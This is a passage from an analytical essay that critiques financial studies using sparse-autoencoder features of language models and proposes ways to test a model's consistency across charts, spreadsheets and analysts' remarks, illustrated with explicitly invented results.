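(In percent. The first two rows use a small neural network, which had the higher AUROC of the two classifiers tried on each input.)

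The accuracies look high only because one class was much more common. For the 1,500 features, the study reports a weighted F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of 0.743. This F1 and an accuracy of 79.3 percent are both possible only if the more common class made up between about 73 and 84 percent of the calls. Always guessing that class might therefore have been at least as accurate as the classifier.

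AUROC doesn't have this problem, and 65.7 is clearly better than the 50 expected from random guessing. But with 1,389 test calls, its standard error is roughly 2 points, so the gain from selecting features could be due to chance. The hidden-state classifier also used the hidden state at a single position, while the features came from the whole transcript. Averaging the hidden states over the transcript would have made the comparison fairer.

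Some of the top features have labels that fit an earnings call, such as positive evaluations, expressions of uncertainty and economic supply. Others concern urban environments, contracts and warranties, American inventions, and measurements in science. Zhang, Liu and Du believe all of these features are relevant to corporate earnings. But a feature for cities may instead pick out property companies or retailers, which may have happened to beat forecasts more often in those years. The feature would then improve the predictions without representing anything about profit. Because the researchers added up activity instead of averaging it, some features may also partly measure the length of the call.

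### From a prediction to a concept

If a feature labelled "sentiment" predicts returns, it doesn't follow that the model understands good and bad news. Chen and colleagues' 2025 version shows why. They sorted their 5,000 most predictive features into 17 groups by label, then trained one classifier on each group alone and another on everything except that group. Using all 5,000 features together gave a Sharpe ratio of 5.51.

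| Group of features | Sharpe ratio of the group alone | Loss when the group is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.81 | 0.54 |
| Finance and markets | 4.89 | 0.42 |
| Dates and times | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Names of companies, people and places | 4.54 | 0.29 |
| Scientific jargon | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Punctuation and symbols | 4.65 | 0.07 |
| Quantities | 3.93 | 0.05 |

When used alone, features labelled as punctuation or scientific jargon predicted returns better than those labelled as sentiment. Chen and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the punctuation result. The hidden state at a full stop can hold the content of the sentence before it, so a "punctuation" feature may respond differently after good and bad news. If so, the label is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, and the feature's success at predicting returns did not reveal this.

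They also conclude from the last row that language models rely exclusively on qualitative reasoning when they process financial news. That conclusion is too strong, because the quantity features alone did slightly better than the sentiment features alone, and the small drop in performance without the quantity features may only mean that other features carry the same information.

Selecting features from such a large pool adds to the uncertainty. If none of the 131,072 features had any connection with returns, about 1,311 would still pass a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues test their classifiers on later years, which guards against chance findings for the classifier as a whole, but not for the interpretation of any one feature. The smaller feature sets in the revision have another flaw. The researchers ranked the features once, using weights averaged over all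 the training periods, so they chose the ten features for predicting 2019 partly with data from 2019 and later. This flaw doesn't affect the result for all 7,278 features.

Gemma's training data may also have included the outcomes being predicted. Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, after most of the news in one study and all of the earnings calls in the other. A feature for a company's name could predict its returns because the training data included articles about its later success. Chen and colleagues reply that small models memorise little, and that any contamination affects both of the methods they compare. The second point supports the comparison, but contamination could still have inflated the ratio of 5.22. Only a test on news from after the model's training could show by how much.

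### What steering changed

Steering gives more direct evidence of what a feature does. Chen and colleagues had Gemma classify each alert as positive or negative for the company. Without steering, it classified 67.6 percent as positive, although only 48.7 percent came before a positive return. Pushing a feature for positive sentiment down by 100 units lowered the share to 58.4 percent, and pushing it up by 100 raised it to 77.4 percent. These effects are moderate for such large pushes, given that 200 was the most that left the output coherent in the check on labels. Telling Gemma in the prompt to be less optimistic was a far cruder method, after which it classified at most 0.2 percent of alerts as positive.

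Pushing the feature down also raised the Sharpe ratio of a strategy based on these answers from 4.24 to 4.51. Chen and colleagues describe this as correcting an optimism bias. Requiring a higher probability before accepting "positive" might have had the same effect without changing any feature, so the gain doesn't show that this feature caused the optimism.

Their experiments on risk are more relevant to invariance. Gemma had to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US government bonds. The more they strengthened a risk-aversion feature, the more likely Gemma was to choose the bonds. A strength calibrated on one wording of the question had almost the same effect on two other wordings, so the feature kept its function when the wording changed. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to testing a financial feature for invariance.

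In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) of Barclays steered a smaller Gemma model with a credit-risk feature as it sorted sentences about companies' financial health into five categories. Steering raised the number of "very positive" sentences it classified correctly from 654 to 953. Nearly all of the gain came from sentences the unsteered model had called "somewhat positive". The number of neutral sentences wrongly called "somewhat positive" also fell, from 132 to 36. Any change that made the model less likely to answer "somewhat positive" could produce both improvements. Steering with random features would have tested this, but Tatsat and Shater report no such control.

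### Headlines, loans and filing deadlines

The evidence for their other uses is weaker. Tatsat and Shater trained a decision tree on features from news headlines to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. They say they evaluated it with an F1 score but don't report the score. The most important features included place names and stock ticker symbols, which might identify particular companies rather than good or bad news.

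For loan applications, they collected features that respond strongly to biased statements and measured what share of the active features these made up in five invented texts. The share was between 36 and 41 percent in the three biased texts, and 25 and 28 percent in the two neutral ones. However, all three biased texts mention women and neither neutral text does, so the features may simply respond to mentions of women. A sentence recommending approval for a single mother with a steady income would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

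They also propose looking up documents whenever finance features account for less than 20 percent of a model's activity, to guard against invented answers. They demonstrate this with one question about a filing deadline. But a model can invent a deadline with all of its finance features active, because these features indicate what an answer is about, not whether it is true. The features were also selected loosely, as the list of top features for the financial domain includes one for cholesterol-lowering drugs.

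### Testing one feature on a chart, a spreadsheet and a remark

These studies used only text (news, transcripts, headlines and short written statements), so none presents the same financial fact in all three forms. Zhang, Liu and Du leave the audio of earnings calls to future work. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) mentions a finding by Gallifant and colleagues that SAE features can transfer between kinds of data. That finding is a reason to test whether a financial feature transfers across the three forms, but it does not show that one does.

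The test needs a vision-language model and an SAE trained only on text, so that nothing in the SAE's training rewards a match. The larger Gemma 3 models accept images, and Karne's experiment with Serbian already used SAEs for them. For the invented company, the inputs could be:

| | Chart | Spreadsheet | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue falls | Bars at 118 and 97 | 118, 97 | "Revenue fell in the third quarter" |
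| Revenue rises | Bars at 97 and 118 | 97, 118 | "Revenue rose in the third quarter" |
| Headcount falls | Bars at 118 and 97 | 118, 97 | "Headcount fell in the third quarter" |

The first two rows contain the same numbers and a change of the same size, so responding to 97 isn't enough to distinguish them. The third row identifies features that respond to any fall. The bars should have no printed values, so the model has to read their heights.

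A researcher would make several hundred such sets, with different companies, figures, wordings and chart styles. Every input would end with the same question, "What happened in the third quarter?", and she would measure the feature at the tokens of that question. The question has to stay the same because it can change which features are active. Chen and colleagues asked Gemma different questions about the same article on the bank BNY Mellon. Features for human resources made up 15 percent of the unusual activity when the question was about employment, and features for passive investing were prominent when it was about the S&P 500.

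To avoid a lucky find, she would choose the feature using the remarks from half of the companies and test it on all three forms for the other half. For each form, she would calculate

D = average activity when revenue falls − average activity when revenue rises

An invariant feature would have a clearly positive D of about the same size for charts, spreadsheets and remarks, and would not activate when only headcount falls. Before seeing the results, the researcher should decide how much variation in D to allow. Cases where the model misreads the chart need a separate analysis, because the misreading may explain both the wrong answer and the inactive feature.

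While the model reads a chart of rising revenue, the researcher would then set the feature to the value it had for a remark about falling revenue. If the model uses the same feature for charts and remarks, it should now answer that revenue fell. She would repeat this for the spreadsheet, and test the opposite direction by removing the feature where revenue does fall. Changing random features by the same amount should have little effect, and the model should still name the company and the quarter correctly.

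If copying one feature from the run on the analyst's remark into the run on the chart did not change the model's answer, the model might still represent falls in a similar way in both. The SAE might have learned one feature for falls in text and another for falls in charts, as Lee and colleagues found for baseball in CLIP. A researcher could check by copying the whole hidden state at the question's tokens instead. If that changed the answer, the model could use information from the remark to answer about the chart, but the single feature would not be enough to carry it.

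## Testing a model on charts, spreadsheets and analysts' remarks before business use

Even if a feature passed every test described so far, the invented company's manager would not know whether she could rely on the model's answers. She also has to give the model the same quarter's data as a chart, as spreadsheet cells and as an analyst's remark, and decide which differences between its answers are mistakes. Some differences are correct, because the three inputs are not equivalent.

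### What each input contains

The spreadsheet cells show a fall of 17.8 percent, and the chart shows roughly the same. The analyst's remark gives only a direction and a judgement, and analysts might disagree about whether the same drop is sharp or ordinary.

The error in the chart's figure depends on how well the model reads the bars. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, misread charts without printed values by about 7 percent on average. If the model read the 118 bar 7 percent too low and the 97 bar 7 percent too high, it would report a fall of 5 percent. With the errors reversed, it would report a fall of 29 percent. If it read both bars 7 percent too high because it misjudged the axis, it would get the percentage right but both amounts wrong.

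A feature for falling revenue could be active for the chart, the spreadsheet and the analyst's remarks while the model loses information the manager needs. The feature might respond alike to a fall of 18 percent and one of 60 percent. It might not distinguish millions from thousands, or the third quarter of the calendar year from the third quarter of a financial year that starts in April. It also might not record whether the figure came from audited accounts, a draft or somebody's opinion.

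In real workbooks, it is often hard to tell which tab or figure to use. The model has to work this out in 24 of the 70 tasks in *GDP.xlsx*, a benchmark of professional workbook requests. A workbook might list projections next to confirmed figures, or contain a total that omits a row. *GDP.pdf* (2026) is a similar benchmark for documents, where answers depend on footnotes, exclusions or superseded sections.

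Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvidFuse* that some report-generating software writes the text before drawing the charts, so the text can include claims that the charts beside them don't support.

### When the format should matter

Invariance should reduce errors caused purely by layout, because the model would represent companies and funds in the same way however the columns were arranged. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on 24 synthetic spreadsheets of private equity investments, some of them rearranged versions of others, all written out as comma-separated text. Two versions of one spreadsheet each listed about 59 companies in five funds, yet average accuracy was 55.2 percent on one and 86.2 percent on the other. Layout may not explain the whole gap, because the easier version included averages for each fund and some of the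 questions asked for averages.

But formatting can carry meaning. Ravnik and colleagues note that their conversion to text discarded colours, borders and bold type. Bold often marks a subtotal in financial spreadsheets, and a model that mistakes a subtotal for an ordinary row may count the same money twice. The answers to 21 of the 70 *GDP.xlsx* tasks depend on layout or formatting, such as a strikethrough that marks a record as different from the others. The source also matters, because an audited figure deserves more weight than an opinion even if both indicate that revenue fell.

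A model can recognize the same concept across formats and still tell the formats apart, because its hidden state can retain the format even when a feature does not vary with it. A good test therefore includes some questions whose answers should stay the same across formats and others whose answers should change. For example, the answer to "Did revenue fall?" should stay the same, but the answer to "By what percentage?" should change for the analyst's remark, because the remark doesn't include that figure and the model should point this out.

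For the chart, the manager has to decide how much error to accept. In *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), experts set a range of acceptable answers for each chart that requires visual estimation. A map of wind speeds might support any answer from 140 to 150 miles per hour, while a growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to within half a centimetre. If a careful person could read each of the company's bars to within 2 million, any answer from about 15 to 21 percent for the fall should count as correct.

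### What published scores can predict

The manager would be taking a risk if she relied on a published score instead of running her own test, because a model can do well on one benchmark and poorly on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had the highest score on *FinSheet-Bench*, 82.4 percent, but scored 26.1 percent on *Chartography* and about 10 percent on *GDP.xlsx*.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose and graded the tasks. Garre and colleagues used specialist charts, such as contour maps and traders' candlestick charts, and kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it. The best score was 45.0 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although leading models score 80 to 90 percent on more ordinary chart benchmarks. The tasks in *GDP.xlsx* come from work in which models had already failed, and an answer must meet all of about 11 criteria. These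 scores probably understate how well the same models handle a simple three-bar chart.

Models also score low on tests of longer spreadsheet work. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which covers building, debugging and visualising business workbooks, the best of eight models completed 34.89 percent of the tasks. Models failed mainly because they inspected the spreadsheet too little and chose the wrong cells. *MBABench* (2026) found that performance on financial spreadsheets fell significantly as the tasks became harder. A manager with a simpler question still needs to test a model on the kind of material she uses.

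### A test with invented results

Suppose the manager collects 200 facts, each about a different company's third quarter. For each fact, she prepares a chart without printed values, a few spreadsheet cells and a short remark. Each contains enough information to answer "Did revenue fall in the third quarter?"

Revenue should fall in only about half of the test cases. Otherwise, a model that always answered that revenue fell would look both consistent and accurate. The test also includes near misses, such as companies where headcount fell but revenue didn't, and tables that list the latest quarter first.

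The invented results are:

| Formats with a correct answer | Facts |
|---|---|
| All three | 140 |
| Cells and remark | 32 |
| Cells and chart | 8 |
| Chart and remark | 4 |
| Cells only | 6 |
| None | 10 |

The model is right about 93 percent of the facts when it receives cells, 88 percent with remarks and 76 percent with charts. Its answers agree across formats for 150 facts, or 75 percent: the 140 it always gets right and the 10 it always gets wrong. The margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is

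1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 800 facts. If many of the facts came from the same few companies, the true uncertainty would be larger, because a model that misreads one of a company's charts may misread the others too.

The other 50 facts have mixed answers. The cross-modality failure rate that van Sprang and colleagues used in REST excludes the 10 facts the model never gets right, so here it is 50/190, or 26 percent. Of the 150 sets of answers that agree, about 7 percent are wrong.

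To find out how much of the disagreement is due to format, the manager sends the model the spreadsheet cells for each fact three times. Suppose the three answers differ for 8 facts, or 4 percent. If the model's answers to charts and remarks vary just as much when resent, random variation accounts for about 4 of the 25 points of disagreement and format for about 21.

She should check that assumption by re-sending the charts as well. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) had TinyChart, a model specialised for charts, convert each of 1,000 charts to a table 20 times. At least one table differed from the others for 99.4 percent of the charts, and the number of rows or columns varied for 49.0 percent. A table with dozens of values has far more chances to change than a single "yes" or "no", so her rate should be much lower, but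 it could easily be higher for charts than for cells.

### Using one format and converting charts to tables

The simplest remedy is to give the model every figure in one format that has tested well. In the invented results, using only the cells would give 93 percent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' work on classifying rows supports this, since the best single format did about as well as combining five. But consistent input doesn't guarantee correct answers. Ravnik and colleagues used the same format for every spreadsheet, and even their best model got about one question in six wrong. The format should also include each figure's unit, period and source, because a conversion can easily drop them.

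Sometimes the manager has only the chart. She could have a model convert it to a table and then work from the table, as long as someone checks the values. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChartAnchor*, tested 24 models on this kind of conversion with 30 types of chart. They supplied the column headings, counted a row as correct only if every entry in it was, and scored the rows by F1. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a usable table for 99.9 percent of the charts, but many of the values in those tables were wrong:

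| Allowed error in each number | GPT-5's row score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6 |
| 5 percent | 45.9 |
| 10 percent | 55.4 |

(Out of 100. The looser levels also allow small spelling differences.)

The first row sets a harsh standard, because even a person can rarely read an exact value from an unlabelled chart. The collection also includes three-dimensional plots and other charts that are much harder to read than a simple bar chart. The low score at 10 percent is more worrying. On average, 77.5 percent of the rows GPT-5 wrote were correct at that level, but it recovered only 53.8 percent of the true rows, which suggests that it often left rows out.

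He and colleagues used simpler charts and found few problems with the structure of the extracted tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the rows, columns and headings right for 194 of 200 charts. Its values were less reliable. The researchers drew 50 charts both with and without printed values. When the model extracted whole tables from these charts, its average error was 1.3 percent with printed values and 7.2 percent without. He and colleagues point out that a wrong number is harder for a user to notice than a missing column.

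In their larger benchmark, whose charts have no printed values, Gemini's average error on bar charts was 3.8 percent of the largest value in the chart. The largest value in the invented company's chart is 120 million, so a typical error would be about 4.5 million per bar. An error of that size could hide or reverse the fall from 120 to 118 million in the second quarter, but not the fall from 118 to 97 million in the third.

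Extracting the table several times can reveal some errors. Berkane and colleagues take the median of the readings for each cell and measure how far the readings typically lie from it:

u = median distance from the median / median

If five readings of the third-quarter bar are 95, 97, 97, 99 and 118, the median is 97. The distances from it are 2, 0, 0, 2 and 21, with a median of 2, so u is about 2 percent. The stray 118, which might have come from the neighbouring bar, does not shift the median. The researchers report that charts with more disagreement tended to have less accurate tables, so a large u is a reason for a person to check the table. But a model that misreads the axis the same way every time will produce five matching wrong readings and a small u.

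Choosing a better model can help much more than repeating the extraction. On Berkane and colleagues' new benchmark, repeated extraction raised Qwen3-VL's score from 52.9 to 56.2 out of 100 and its cost from $0.63 to $9.03 per 1,000 charts. A single extraction with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 and cost $11.09 per 1,000 charts.

The evidence that conversion improves the final answer is weaker. When Upadhyay and colleagues converted financial documents to text and retrieved the relevant passages, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56 to 61.3 percent. That is four more correct answers out of 75, and the model dates from 2024. Van Sprang and colleagues got mixed results when they had models transcribe a picture of text before answering.

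A person can check a chart's conversion to a table by redrawing the chart from the table and laying it over the original. A bar of the wrong height is much easier to spot this way than by comparing the numbers with the original chart.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Once the figures are in a table, the model doesn't have to do the calculations. The three best configurations in Ravnik and colleagues' test answered 94 percent of simple lookups correctly, but only 33 percent of questions that asked for the median ratio of debt to earnings across funds. The researchers propose using a model to extract the values and ordinary code to do the rest. A formula for percentage decrease will always return 17.8 percent for a drop from 118 to 97.

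They did not test this proposal, and they are too optimistic in expecting the drop in accuracy on complex questions to disappear entirely, because correct code still gives a wrong answer when it starts from a wrong number. If each lookup is right 94 percent of the time and errors are independent, a calculation that needs ten values has all ten right only about 54 percent of the time. Accuracy was higher than 94 percent on the simplest lookups, and four of the top five configurations made no errors when asked what a particular company was worth at purchase.

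*GDP.xlsx* suggests what problems remain when models can run code. The models it tested could use Python and spreadsheet software, yet all of them failed most of their attempts. The researchers examined four failures, and in each the answer left out evidence that was in the file. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that a workbook did not identify who was handling a certification, although another tab did. Four examples can't show how common such failures are, but none of them was an arithmetic error. The researchers note that a few lines of Python could have listed every tab, comment, filter and embedded image. Code can therefore help a model find evidence as well as do calculations, if the model uses it to search.

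### Comparing formats and asking a person

Another option is to supply the same fact in more than one form. Putting a chart and a table in the same prompt helped some of Ho and colleagues' models and hurt others. The manager could instead ask about each form separately and compare the answers. In the invented test, her options would perform as follows:

| Procedure | Correct out of 200 | Facts a person checks |
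|---|---|---|
| Use the chart | 152 | 0 |
| Use the cells | 186 | 0 |
| Take the majority answer from three formats | 184 | 0 |
| Have a person check whenever the formats disagree | 190 | 50 |

(Assuming that the person is always right.)

The vote does slightly worse than the cells alone. It corrects 4 errors, but for 6 other facts the chart and the remark outvote the correct answer from the cells. Having a person check the disagreements is the most accurate procedure, but it takes 50 checks to get only 4 more correct answers than the cells alone. Comparing formats makes more sense when no single format is clearly better or when a mistake would be very expensive.

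Having a person check only low-confidence answers could save work, but confidence helped Zhang and colleagues find decisions that changed with the format, not errors that stayed the same across formats. Neither checking for low confidence nor comparing formats would reliably catch the invented model's errors on the 10 facts it always gets wrong.

To look for such errors, the manager should also check a random sample of the answers that agree. If she checked 30 of the 150, she would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10 errors. She would then have to look for what the errors have in common, because finding one would not correct the rest.

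Ravnik and colleagues warn that when a model gets one question in six wrong, checking its answers may take nearly as long as extracting the figures by hand. They report that finance professionals typically expect about 97 percent accuracy from automated work, though this is a rule of thumb, not a formal standard.

### Whether to monitor features as well

Output tests measure what the manager cares about and work with any model she can send a question to. Monitoring features requires access to hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. She would need an open model and someone able to find and test the features.

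A monitor could warn about a single answer without needing a second format or a repeated request. Suppose it caught 80 percent of the errors the model makes with cells and raised a false alarm on 10 percent of its correct answers. It would flag about 11 of the 14 wrong answers and about 19 of the 186 correct ones. A person who checked those 30 answers could correct 11 errors, far more per answer checked than comparing formats allowed.

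Those rates are hypothetical. None of the financial studies described earlier measured how well a feature predicts wrong answers. A monitor would also have to predict wrong answers better than the model's own confidence does, and that confidence is much easier to obtain. The manager could measure this only by comparing the monitor's warnings with answers she already knows to be right or wrong, so she would have to build the output test first.

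A feature that responds alike to falling revenue in charts, spreadsheets and analysts' remarks would be a poor monitor for errors by itself. It could be active at its usual strength while the model reported the wrong percentage, confused thousands with millions or treated a forecast as an audited result. If it was inactive, the SAE might just have missed the concept. A probe trained directly on known errors might work better, but it could fail on new kinds of chart or new wordings.

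Features may be more useful for explaining a known error. If the model wrongly says that revenue didn't fall and the feature is inactive, the model may have misread the bars, and converting the chart to a table could help. If the feature is active, the problem more likely arose later, and rewording the question might be worth trying. The manager can do some of this diagnosis without access to hidden states by asking the model to write down the two revenue figures before it answers.
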